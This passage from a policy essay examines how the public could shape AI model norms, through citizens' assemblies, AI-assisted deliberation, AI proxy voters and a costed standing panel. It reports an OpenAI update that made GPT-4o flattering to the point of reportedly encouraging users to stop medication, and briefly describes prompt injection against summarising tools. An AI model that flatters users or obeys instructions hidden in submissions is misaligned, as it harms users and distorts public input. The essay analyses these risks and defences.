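Only the developer can train its model on the results. Its staff also know what the model can do and can test whether a new rule works. An outside assembly might produce recommendations too vague to use, and a developer that had no part in the process might feel free to ignore them.

A month earlier, Landemore herself had proposed a large role for the labs in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. They would use their chatbots to consult the world within months because, she argued, nobody else could reach so many people so quickly. OpenAI had reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. Online discussions between people would follow, then local and national assemblies, and finally a global assembly convened by the United Nations. The result would have moral weight but no legal force. Landemore had advised OpenAI's 2023 grant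 programme and complained that it fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

The two essays are compatible if the labs collect opinions and an independent body settles the conclusions. But an early draft can shape everything after it, as the example of the rule at 85 shows. Landemore acknowledges that the chatbots summarising people's answers are not neutral and can express more extreme values than the average person in any country surveyed.

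The French case is the best reply to the claim that the body with the power to act should run the process. Macron had far more power to carry out the convention's proposals than any outside organiser would have, and his government still weakened many of them. Power to act on recommendations is useful only if the organiser also has a reason to use it. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* quotes OpenAI's 2023 statement that its first experiments were not meant to be binding "at least for now". A developer could answer this criticism by committing in advance to adopt certain kinds of recommendation, or to publish its reasons for refusing.

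### Or does the decision belong to elected bodies?

When Borne praised the climate convention in the French parliament, one opposition member asked whether drawing lots was really democracy, and another replied that democracy was in the Assembly. Voters can remove their representatives but not the members of a citizens' assembly. A legislature can also bind every developer, including those that never consult anyone. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom the Odyssean Institute cites, argues that involving the public directly in AI takes many resources and is the wrong remedy. He would instead make existing administrative and executive processes more democratic.

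Supporters of assemblies can reply that elected bodies are leaving many of these decisions to others. Austin (2026) complains in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials are making these decisions without political accountability, although 57 percent of Americans want immediate federal regulation. A national parliament also represents only some of a chatbot's users. A government that could write the rules for a chatbot's political answers might use them to protect itself from criticism.

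Legislators could avoid that last danger by regulating the process and leaving the content of the norms to others. They could require developers to publish proposed changes, hear objections and give reasons, much as Oakland's ordinance does for the police. *What an AI citizens’ assembly should and should not decide* suggests a related division of work, in which an assembly sets limits before an emergency, officials handle the emergency, and the assembly then reviews whether they acted legitimately.

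But official backing would not make an assembly independent in practice. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a proposed council of 100 representative citizens who would serve two-year terms and select three constitutions for AI models. Experts from government and industry would compile the members' training materials, and AI labs would supply some of the constitutions. The members could choose among the texts but not write their own. If every text allowed a practice that most members opposed, they would have no way to vote against it.

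## Can AI tools lower the burden of taking part without taking over the choice?

AI tools can take over much of the reading and writing that tires people out, and people can check most of that help before they vote. A model that votes on a person's behalf saves far more effort, but in the studies so far, models have had too little information about individuals to settle close questions. They also tend to give similar answers on behalf of different people, so their mistakes may not cancel out.

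### Four uses

| What the tool does | What the person still does | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Explains an issue | Decides and votes | It makes one option sound more reasonable |
| Summarises many contributions | Writes one and checks the summary | It leaves out or misstates some views |
| Drafts common ground | States a view and judges the draft | Vague wording hides a disagreement |
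| Votes in a person's place | Corrects mistakes, if they notice them | It casts votes the person would not have cast |

A language model can explain the changes to a long document in seconds, which would have helped Facebook's voters in 2012. An organiser could test whether such explanations steer people by randomly assigning participants explanations from different developers' models. If people who read the explanation of a Model Spec change from OpenAI's own model supported the change more often than people who read one from a rival's model, at least one of the explanations was slanted.

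Summaries mainly save the organiser's time. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, notes that a US agency had to process 700,000 comments to change one number in an air pollution standard. One person spending two minutes on each comment would need about 13 years of full-time work to read them all. Caputo argues that AI could help agencies get through such records and help courts, Congress and the public check the decisions that follow.

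A short summary of 700,000 comments can easily omit a point that only one in 200 makes, even though 3,500 people would have made it. Reading 500 comments at random would give a 92 percent chance of finding it at least once. Caputo wants agencies to document the purpose, testing and version of every AI system they use in a decision. A developer that summarises comments with its own model could do the same, and could publish the comments so that outsiders could summarise them with other models.

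### Drafting common ground

The best-known drafting tool is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Science* in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a group write their opinions. One model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how strongly the members would endorse each one. The members then criticise a draft, and the system revises it.

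The researchers tested the system in 2023 with 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 percent of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups were less divided afterwards. The first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, but the revised drafts gave minority opinions more than their proportional share.

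That paper describes the system's speed, fairness and ability to handle many groups as more important than its lead over human mediators. But participants still have to read, write and come back, so the system helps an organiser short of mediators more than it helps tired participants. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* cites evidence that some groups are much less willing to accept AI mediation, so the system could also make self-selection worse.

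*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation, which Habermas himself did not think should aim at consensus. Fish, Gölz and colleagues developed an alternative called generative social choice, which produces several statements that represent opinions in proportion to their support. If it produces five statements, a view shared by a fifth of participants should appear in one of them. This gives a developer a fairer picture of disagreement, but the developer still has to choose a rule.

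Even a statement that everyone accepts may be too vague to use. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website, described in *Habermolt*, where AI agents deliberate for their owners. The agents write opinions, propose group statements and rank one another's proposals. The researchers used two language models as judges to compare the winning statements with those from nine other methods.

| Method | How often judges preferred it to a basic AI summary | How ready it was to implement (1 to 5) |
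|---|---|---|
| Agents propose and rank statements | 62% and 93% | 2.2 and 1.5 |
| One model writes a statement, told to be specific | 26% and 87% | 3.9 and 2.9 |

Each pair of figures gives the first judge's score and then the second's. The judges based their preferences on each agent's profile and opinion, and nobody asked the owners. Both judges found the specific statements easier to implement but disagreed about how much support those statements lost. Specificity matters for model norms because a vague rule leaves the developer's staff to decide what it means in training.

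### Buterin's proposal

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants AI to go further and vote. In January 2026 he argued that when people have to make decisions every week, they take part eagerly for about a month and then lose interest, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026). He was describing decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) and gave no figures.

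In a post on X on 21 February, Vitalik Buterin proposed that DAO members "use personal LLMs to solve the attention problem" (quoted in Rodrigues, 2026, *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance*). DAOs face thousands of decisions in many fields, and most people lack the time or skill to master even one. Ordinary delegation saves their attention but concentrates power, and supporters lose their influence once they have delegated their votes.

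Under Buterin's proposal, each person's model would learn from their writing, conversations and stated preferences, then vote on routine matters by itself. It would refer important questions to its owner. It would also refer any question on which it could not confidently predict the owner's vote, and include the relevant background. Cryptography would keep votes secret, which would make bribery harder and stop small holders from copying large ones. Buterin also wants tools that pool what participants know before they answer, because averaging poorly informed opinions does not produce an informed decision. He rejects letting AI govern on its own as "dystopian".

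The proposal would avoid giving one well-known delegate thousands of votes. But if most people used the same company's model, the company could have as much influence as such a delegate, and that influence would be harder to see.

### What have pilots measured?

NEAR, another blockchain, announced plans to try something similar. Its governance body, House of Stake, said it was developing "verifiable AI delegates" and would study with Stanford University's OpenLab whether AI agents could reduce voter fatigue and improve representation. But its plan for April to December 2026 focuses on economic policy and doesn't mention AI delegates.

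That plan does include figures on human delegation. Of 425 accounts that had locked tokens to vote, only 139 had delegated to another account. House of Stake concluded that people who lock tokens usually want direct influence. A proxy may therefore appeal more to holders who have never locked any, but the figures don't cover them.

A proof that nobody had tampered with an AI proxy's model would not show that the proxy voted as its owner wanted. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Web 4.0* that current proof systems can't formally verify even a language model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards.

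Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025), in *DAO-AI*, simulated an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. Its choices matched the final result 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.6 percent for the average human voter. The AI voter could see how voting was going, but its choices still matched the result 91.7 percent of the time when it chose at the start.

Most of these votes were easy to predict, because the winning option had 94 percent of the voting power on average. On the 156 contested proposals, where the winner had 60 percent or less, the agent matched the result 54 percent of the time. On the contested proposals with a simple for-or-against choice, it matched 58 percent, which is within the margin of error of a coin toss.

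The agent's task also differed from the one Buterin has in mind. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes AI representatives that vote as a person would from those that vote in the person's best interests. Capponi and colleagues told their agent to choose whatever would maximise the organisation's long-term growth, so their results can't show how well a model predicts one member's vote.

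### How well do models know a particular person?

A study in Brazil came closer to measuring that. During the 2022 presidential election, 267 people made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes how researchers trained six language models on half of the participants and had them predict the choices of the other half. For each person in the second half, the models received only characteristics such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning.

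The best model was right 77 percent of the time, and most of the others about 70 percent. They usually did better than a simple rule that assumes left-wing people always prefer the left-wing candidate's policies. But all six were less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for liberals, and less accurate for people without a college education, even when the researchers trained them on equal numbers from each group. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better.

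The predictions were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. Responses from a random 5 percent of participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30 percent of the variation in the policies' popularity among all 267. Adding a model's predictions for other participants raised that to about 75 percent. The benefit shrank as the sample of real people grew.

More information about a person may help surprisingly little. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested "digital twins", models that imitate particular people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives the average scores across 164 outcomes.

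| Source of the answers | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| Model with the full profile | 0.748 |

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* examines digital twins, AI models that imitate how particular people answer questions. The correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they imitated was only about 0.2. Almost 90 percent of the twins' improvement over random answers came from the underlying model's general knowledge of how people respond. The twins could often guess a typical answer but were poor at telling who would give a different one. The paper concludes that they stay too close to the underlying model.

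AI proxies can be accurate and still represent people badly. If 75 percent of people support a rule and every person's proxy votes for it, the proxies are right 75 percent of the time, but the result shows no dissent from the other 25 percent.

Opinions on Habermolt show a similar tendency. When agents wrote from memory, the average similarity between opinions in the same discussion was 0.745, on a scale where identical texts score 1. It was 0.649 when agents first interviewed their owners about the topic, though only 33 opinions came from interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Agents with longer profiles did not produce more distinctive opinions.

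Owners may not notice these problems. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in the UK help design agents to represent them on household energy questions. Most thought their agents represented them well. When Fell asked the people and their agents the same new questions, agreement was mixed, and the agents' answers were more alike and more decisive than the people's. Fell suggests that helping to build an agent can make people trust it too much. A sample of 12 is too small to show how common this is, but organisers shouldn't rely on satisfaction ratings to judge how well an agent represents someone.

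### How a 90 percent accurate proxy can lose a vote

Suppose 1,000 people have proxies, and 520 of them support a new rule while 480 oppose it. Each proxy is 90 percent likely to vote as its owner would, so about 100 votes are wrong. If the proxies of *a* supporters and *b* opponents vote the wrong way, the rule gets 520 − *a* + *b* votes.

| Supporters' votes cast wrongly | Opponents' votes cast wrongly | Votes for | Votes against | Result |
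|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 48 | 516 | 484 | passes |
| 60 | 40 | 500 | 500 | tie |
| 70 | 30 | 480 | 520 | fails |
| 100 | 0 | 420 | 580 | fails |

In the first row, the proxies are equally accurate for both sides, and the errors nearly cancel. If the errors are also independent, chance reverses the result only about 4 percent of the time, and almost never with a million voters. In the third row, the proxies are 87 percent accurate for supporters and 94 percent accurate for opponents, which is enough to defeat the rule. More voters would not help, because with the same error rates among a million people, the rule would still lose 48 to 52 percent.

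The organiser can measure this lean by asking a random sample of owners to vote for themselves, then correcting the proxies' total by the average difference between the owners' votes and their proxies' votes. With a million proxies that are 90 percent accurate, a sample of 1,000 owners would give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Without proxies, polling the same 1,000 people would give a margin of about 3 points, and matching the corrected result would take 2,500 people.

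With the 77 percent accuracy that the best model achieved in Brazil, this simple correction would do hardly better than the poll alone. Good proxies could therefore make a human sample more informative, but the organiser would still need the sample.

### Would asking the owner solve the problem?

Buterin's main safeguard is that a model would consult its owner when unsure, which requires it to recognise when it doesn't know enough. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models systematically fail to tell whether a person's stated preferences settle a choice. A proxy could then cast a vote its owner never authorised and present it as the owner's preference.

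A proxy that did identify decisions beyond its limits might refer too many of them to its owner. If a DAO made 2,000 decisions a year and the proxy referred 5 percent of them, the owner would face about two a week. Buterin himself says a weekly decision is enough to wear people out.

Users may also ignore requests to check their agents' work. Habermolt emails users every week about an action their agent has taken, picked because it seems likely to misrepresent them. Yet of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the figure doesn't show how many never looked. When users did correct their profiles, their agents' earlier contributions to similar discussions did not change.

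If an owner doesn't reply, the proxy can guess or abstain. Guessing defeats the purpose of asking. Abstaining is safer, but the busiest people would then lose their votes on the questions the model rated most important or uncertain.

### When the developer's model speaks for the public

A proxy's errors could also be biased towards the current norms if it is made by the developer whose norms are under discussion. The developer has already trained the model to follow those norms, and digital twins tend to stay close to their underlying model.

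Suppose 55 percent of users want a chatbot to answer medical questions more freely, and a cautious model votes on users' behalf. The model records the wrong answer for 15 percent of those who want the change and 4 percent of everyone else. It is right for about 90 percent of people, but recorded support for the change falls to 48.6 percent. The developer then keeps the cautious rule and trains the next model on it, and that model votes for users in the next round. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it, though no study has yet measured whether it does.

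The problem is worse if the proxy votes based on its estimate of its owner's best interests, because the developer's training shapes that estimate. Similarly, people in Fell's study liked the idea of an agent that chose their energy tariff, but some doubted they could trust one from an energy supplier.

Gudiño-Rosero argues that competition reduces the risk of manipulation and capture because people can switch to another company's model. A developer could let participants use a rival company's model as their proxy or run an open model themselves. Habermolt accepts agents from outside the site, which probably use a wider range of models. But their opinions were just as similar to one another as those of the site's own agents, so different companies' models may share the same defaults.

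An independent organiser could run the same profiles through several companies' models and publish how each set of proxies voted. A large difference would show that the choice of model affected the result. If all the models shared a bias, only a comparison with real people's votes would reveal it.

### Cheap text and missing people

AI also makes it easy to fake public support. The problem predates chatbots. In 2021, New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to the US communications regulator about internet rules in 2017 were fake. Such campaigns are often detectable because they repeat the same text, but a language model can word every comment differently. Even at one cent each, 100,000 distinct comments would cost $1,000.

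Banning AI-written comments would be a mistake, because someone who writes poorly in English or finds typing difficult may use a chatbot to express an opinion that is entirely their own. It matters more whether a real person sent the comment and agrees with it than whether AI wrote it. Identity checks can help confirm that a real person is involved, but they exclude some people. The organiser could instead contact a random sample of commenters and ask whether they sent their comments and still agree with them.

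The organiser can also give people less reason to flood the process with comments by using open comments to find arguments and a random sample of users to measure support. A thousand versions of one argument would then count once. Fake comments could still bury a good point, but a summarising tool could group the repetitions.

Buterin suggests using prediction markets to filter out poor proposals. AI agents would bet on whether each proposal would be accepted and earn money when they were right. This might work where voters make the final decision. But in a consultation on model norms, the agents would be betting on what the developer would accept, so the market would filter out the proposals that most challenged the company.

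People can also use submissions to attack the summarising tool. In September 2025, ForkLog reported, Buterin warned that if an AI allocated funding, people would hide instructions wherever they could telling it to give them all the money. Someone commenting on a model specification could likewise include an instruction to describe their view as the majority's. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks using data from a British deliberation experiment and studied a defence that tries to detect hidden instructions, converts opinions into a structured form before combining them, and trains the model further to make it harder to manipulate.

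Proxies can also create a record of participation after their owners have stopped taking part. Habermolt's 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions, about 15 each, and owners did not need to know about most of the discussions their agents joined. If a developer counted proxies as participants, reported turnout could stay at 100 percent of registered users even if nobody read anything, which would hide fatigue. The developer should therefore report how many people in each round voted themselves or approved their proxy's vote, and list the remaining proxy votes separately.

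## How could a standing process for AI norms be kept open?

A developer that revises its norms twice a year could ask a paid, randomly selected panel two questions in each round, replace a third of the members each time, and respond publicly to every recommendation. With 120 members in one country, this would cost roughly $860,000 a year. Evidence from older institutions supports the main features of this design, but most of the exact numbers are judgement calls.

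### One round, step by step

A small secretariat, independent of the developer, would run the panel. Members would serve for three rounds, or 18 months. Each round would have six steps:

1. The developer publishes the changes it already intends to make, so that outsiders can later see what the panel altered.
2. The secretariat draws new members by lot, using quotas, and introduces them to the work.
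3. The panel questions experts who disagree with one another, discusses two questions and votes on recommendations. The developer sets one of the questions, and members who left after the previous round chose the other.
4. The developer drafts new wording, and the panel checks it against the recommendations.
5. The developer publishes a reply to every recommendation, with reasons for any refusal.
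6. The 40 members whose terms are ending choose a question for the next panel.

The last step follows a principle in G1000's *Proposal for a model of permanent citizen involvement* (2018), the expert design for East Belgium's citizens' council. That design kept the people who set the agenda separate from those who decide on the content. Departing members know how the panel works, but they won't vote on the question they choose. In another precedent, Paris's permanent assembly can put at least one issue a year on its own agenda, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Permanent citizens' assembly in Paris*.

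Departing members would choose from topics that anyone could raise through an open channel. G1000 recommended that each topic have at least 100 supporters and a page of explanation. Madrid's first public proposal website had attracted about 6,000 submissions, most of them poorly prepared. G1000 also suggested that organisers stop counting a topic's supporters at 100, so that topics don't compete on popularity.

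A developer with millions of users might require 500 supporters for a topic to qualify. Someone could buy 500 fake supporters, but that would only put their topic on a list from which 40 departing members, originally drawn by lot, choose. If 200 topics qualified, each described on one page and read by five of those members, each member would read 25 pages.

G1000 suggested that if at least 80 percent of an assembly supported a recommendation, parliament's lawyers would help turn it into a proposed law and parliament would vote on it. An AI developer could promise to adopt recommendations with that much support unless its board publicly refused within 60 days.

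The panel also needs a way to report disagreement. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose marking each provision of an AI constitution as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A provision would count as contested only if the disagreement survived informed discussion, concerned values rather than facts, and divided social groups, not just individuals. It would then include a minority version alongside the main one. The same people would draft both, because a separate team might write the minority version badly.

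### How many invitations, hours and dollars?

In each round, 40 members finish their terms. Suppose 8 of the other 80 leave early, so the secretariat has 48 places to fill. If it wants five volunteers per place to meet its quotas, it needs 240 volunteers. At a 3 percent acceptance rate, that takes

240 ÷ 0.03 = 8,000 invitations.

The first round has 120 places to fill, so it takes 20,000. To start the rotation, a lottery would give a third of the first members a one-round term and another third a two-round term.

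Standing panels elsewhere have sent fewer invitations per place. Mehr Demokratie's *When sortition becomes an institution* reports that Stavanger, Norway, invited 5,000 people for 33 places, and Aachen, Germany, invited 3,500 for 56. If 3 percent of those invited had accepted, Stavanger would have had four to five volunteers per place and Aachen fewer than two. With so few volunteers, organisers can do little to correct a skewed pool.

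*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) describes the usual precautions against dropouts as using alternates or starting with a larger panel. A standing panel can also fill gaps at its next draw, and each replacement would serve the rest of the departed member's term.

| Task | Hours per round |
|---|---|
| Reading and questioning experts | 4 |
| Discussing and voting on two questions | 12 |
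| Checking the developer's draft | 2 |
| Reviewing its replies or, for departing members, choosing the next question | 2 |
| Reserve for one urgent question | 4 |
| Maximum | 24 |

New members would spend another six hours on an introduction. A full term would take at most 78 hours, or an average of one hour a week. The cap includes the urgent question so that a crisis doesn't add to anyone's hours.

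| Item | Assumption | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | 3 staff at $60,000 each for six months | $180,000 |
| Members' pay | 3,168 hours at $30 | $95,040 |
| Outside audit | fixed budget | $50,000 |
| Facilitators | 12 people for 32 hours at $100 | $38,400 |
| Childcare, equipment and other support | $250 per member | $30,000 |
| Experts and briefings | fixed budget | $20,000 |
| Invitations | 8,000 at $2 | $16,000 |
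| Total | | $429,440 |

This is close to what some single assemblies cost. Petaluma, California, spent $450,000 on one that met over five weekends, according to New America's *Dollars for Democracy* (2025). Involve's *How much does a citizens’ assembly cost?* gives a range of £150,000 to £750,000.

A local assembly can be much cheaper. The sample budget in Involve's *Frequently asked questions*, for about 50 people meeting for 32 hours, totals £66,000 to £107,500, or £41 to £67 per hour of a member's time. The AI panel costs $136 per hour. It would cost $63 without the secretariat and the audit, so most of the extra money pays for permanence and outside checks.

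Permanent bodies can still disappear. Mehr Demokratie reports that Madrid abolished its lottery-selected body after a change of government, and that the Japanese town of Toyoyama stopped its yearly assemblies after twelve years. A developer could pay for three years of its panel in advance, about $2.6 million, through an independent fund, which would make it harder for the developer to cancel the panel after an unwelcome recommendation.

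### Which parts rest on evidence?

| Feature | Evidence or precedent | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery with quotas | Climate Assembly UK kept the usual participants from dominating | 120 members and five volunteers per place |
| Pay | Attendance stayed high at a paid assembly, though other support may explain this | $30 an hour |
| Rotation | Porto Alegre's councillors kept their seats after removing their term limits | Three rounds per term |
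| Cap on hours | Voters facing long ballots skipped more contests and favoured the status quo | 24 hours per round |
| Open channel | Facebook's 30 percent threshold required more votes as its membership grew | A fixed 500 supporters |
| Questions chosen by participants | Whoever writes the options can change the result | One question in two |
| Published replies | East Belgium's parliament must give reasons for refusals, but this doesn't show that replies change decisions | Automatic adoption at 80 percent unless the board refuses |

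Nobody has tested the whole combination on AI norms. The developer could test parts of it, for example by randomly varying the pay offered in invitations or the length of the briefings.

### When should the developer ask at all?

Consulting people wastes their time if their answers can't change anything. The developer shouldn't consult the panel on decisions it has already made or on rules set by law. If a question is factual, such as whether a warning reduces self-harm, the developer should run a test. When people already have settled views, a poll is enough. The panel should consider choices between values where the developer is willing to accept either answer.

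A fixed calendar lets members plan ahead and makes it harder for the developer to postpone an awkward subject. But a serious problem may arise just after a round has ended, and staff may invent questions to fill a round when there is little to discuss. *The urban right to AI* recommends reviewing city AI systems both on a schedule and in response to signals such as changes in who uses a system, persistent disagreement and clusters of complaints.

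*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, a proposal first made in 2025, describes how such clusters could lead to action. People report particular experiences with an AI system. An administrator combines the reports over time to look for patterns, and certain patterns trigger an investigation or a change. Collecting complaints is not enough to bring about action. The US consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond, but the proposal found no sign that patterns in the complaints had led to enforcement. The US vaccine reporting system looks for side effects that people report unusually often. Later analysis of its reports helped show that heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination mainly affected younger men.

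AI companies already respond to clusters of informal complaints. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and some users reported that it encouraged them to stop taking their medication. Complaints spread on social media, and the company reversed the update about a week later. The proposal contrasts this with Reddit posts about people developing "spiritual delusions" after long conversations with ChatGPT, which produced no comparable response. The delusions were probably harder to fix, but screenshots of the flattery were also more entertaining to share. A formal reporting system would depend less on how entertaining a complaint is.

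Someone still has to decide how many reports make a cluster. Suppose each of 200 topics normally attracts 40 reports a week. An alarm set at 60 reports would go off by chance about ten times in six months across all topics. An alarm set at 80 would almost never do so, but it would usually miss a problem that increased reports by half. These figures assume that people report independently, but a viral post could prompt hundreds of reports, and a competitor or campaign group could organise as many.

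An alarm should therefore start an inquiry. The secretariat could contact a random sample of the people who complained while the developer checks whether the model's behaviour has changed. A plain fault should be repaired quickly, without a panel. The four reserve hours are for cases where the repair involves a choice between values, such as how affectionate a chatbot should be towards a lonely user.

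The developer knows most about its own system, but it might ignore or hide the findings. An outside group has less information and often struggles to keep its funding. The secretariat could receive the reports directly and publish weekly totals, so the developer couldn't quietly dismiss a cluster of them. The calendar would still be necessary for problems that people don't notice or don't know how to report.

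### An audit that could detect drift

Outside auditors would publish five measures after every round.

| Measure | Expected reading | Reading that would signal drift |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers' share of the panel | about 40% | below 33%, which suggests longer terms, or above 50%, which suggests many early departures |
| Members leaving early, by group | about 10% per round | one group leaves twice as fast as another over four rounds |
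| Effective number of deciders among people whose proposals the developer adopts | steady or rising | it falls over two years and the same names recur |
| Views of people who refused | within 9 points of volunteers' views | a larger gap in the same direction for two rounds |
| Questions set by participants | 50% | less than half over a year |

Comparing dropout between groups takes several rounds of data because few members leave in each round. Assos and colleagues found that dropout rates differed between groups across 25 citizens' assemblies, so some difference is likely here too. Suppose the 80 continuing members include 40 graduates and 40 others, and 4 graduates and 8 others leave. Chance could easily explain that gap. If the same happened in four consecutive rounds, the totals would be 16 of 160 graduates and 32 of 160 others, and chance would produce a gap that large only about one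 time in 80.

To calculate the effective number of deciders, the auditors would trace each adopted change to whoever proposed it. They would count the developer as one proposer, and would also have to count people working for the same organisation as one. Suppose a revision makes 20 changes, of which the developer's staff proposed 14 and six outsiders proposed one each. The effective number is about 2, or 6 without the developer. If one campaign group had proposed all six outside changes, the second figure would be 1. Publishing both figures would help distinguish dominance by the developer from dominance by an outside group.

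To follow up on refusals, auditors could randomly choose 200 of the 7,760 people who were invited but didn't volunteer, and pay them to answer five short questions that every volunteer had also answered. With 240 volunteers and 200 refusers, a gap of up to about 9 percentage points between the two groups' answers could be due to chance. Some people will refuse the follow-up too, so a small gap can't prove that the panel resembles the public.

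Beltoft and colleagues also suggest watching for a group whose position appears as the minority version in revision after revision. This could indicate capture, but a group that makes up 10 percent of the public will also lose most votes in a fair process, so the auditors would need to check whether anyone had answered the group's arguments.

A simulation by the same researchers suggests that their process would withstand bad faith from half of all citizens, but only if well-intentioned people held 75 percent of the seats in the deciding body. A lottery among those citizens would give well-intentioned people about half the seats. On a panel of 120, their chance of reaching 75 percent would be less than one in a million.

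### Would rotation hand power to permanent staff?

Term limits in American state legislatures provide the best evidence. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011) reviewed research on the 15 states that had them. Legislators and other observers in those states attributed more influence to governors and civil servants than people in other states did. Inexperienced legislators also supervised government agencies less. California's legislature became less likely to change the governor's budget, according to PPIC, a policy research institute.

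The evidence that legislatures' own staff gained power is weaker than the evidence that governors did. Carey, Niemi and Powell concluded that power had moved towards governors and "possibly legislative staffers". The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Limits* cites little evidence that staff had used turnover to impose their own views. The developer is more like the governor than the secretariat is, because it controls the information and carries out the decisions. Rotating the panel's members may therefore strengthen the developer, which the panel is supposed to check.

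Replacing members gradually would help. In Michigan's upper house, 84 percent of members were new in 2001, compared with an expected 40 percent of the AI panel. But panel members would serve part-time for only 18 months, while even the strictest state term limits allowed six years. The panel could also help appoint the head of the secretariat, as G1000 proposed for East Belgium, and limit that person to one five-year term. An advisory group with opposing views could check the briefings.

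These safeguards reduce the problem but don't remove it. Longer terms would give members more experience, but would also take more of their time and give lobbyists longer to cultivate them. Niemi and Rulison found that term limits disrupted long relationships between lobbyists and powerful legislators, but that new legislators relied more on lobbyists for information. Term limits did not bring more women or members of minorities into legislatures, so the panel would depend on its lottery and quotas for diversity.

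### Do newcomers know enough?

About 72 of the 120 members would have served before and could help the others. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) describes how a long-running British panel on energy use did this when it replaced seven members partway through. The newcomers spent a day learning what the panel had discussed so far, with help from five existing members.

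Niemi and Rulison report that term-limited legislators knew less about issues and procedure, but that their laws were not clearly better or worse than other states' laws. Experienced staff may have made up the difference, which would again show how much newcomers depend on permanent employees. Lack of expertise is therefore a weak objection to letting the panel choose between values, but a stronger objection to letting members draft technical wording by themselves, so the developer writes the text and members check it.

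### Do quotas miss the people worst affected?

Suppose a rule mainly affects 1 percent of the public, such as people with a rare disability. A panel of 120 chosen by simple lottery would have a 30 percent chance of including none of them. About 360 people would serve over three years, and the chance of including none of those affected would fall to 3 percent.

*Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) studies whether organisers can guarantee small groups a place over time, rather than leaving it to chance, while still representing large groups proportionally on every panel. But a small group's member who serves in 2027 can't help with a decision made in 2029, and one person among 120 is easy to outvote.

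The objection is right that quotas alone are not enough. When a question mainly concerns one group, the secretariat should pay people from that group to give evidence and comment on the draft. Individual reports can also reveal harm to people who would never join a panel. Someone in a mental health crisis may be unable to join a panel or file a report, so relatives and clinicians should be able to report problems too.

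### Can the company ignore the panel?

The strongest objection to a standing process is that a company controls the agenda of any process it runs. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public therefore also needs ways to challenge decisions from outside. This requires people who can organise, institutions that divide power, and information that doesn't come from the company.

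The open channel, secretariat and audit provide some of each. Published replies also make a refusal visible, and advance funding keeps the panel going afterward. But a developer willing to accept bad publicity can still refuse everything. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that the authority to govern AI should therefore belong to public institutions. The panel has only influence unless it is backed by a law or an enforceable contract, which could at least require the developer to hold the rounds, provide the information and give reasons.

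### Can anyone sample the whole world?

The example design covers one country, and no list of everyone in the world exists from which to select a global panel. Reaching large numbers of people is easier. Landemore notes that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. But all of them already used Claude and chose to answer.

A developer could run separate panels in six regions for about $5.2 million a year, not including translation between them. Landemore recommends reporting regional differences instead of averaging them. The developer could sometimes use different default settings where regions disagree. It could also leave some provisions open, as Beltoft and colleagues suggest for cases where countries' laws conflict.

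However, some rules have to be the same everywhere, and for those someone must decide how much each region counts. Giving every region one vote and giving every person one vote can produce opposite answers, and a lottery can't settle which is right. So the objection holds against any claim to speak for the world. A developer can still consult particular populations, provided it says which ones and doesn't present their answer as everyone's.
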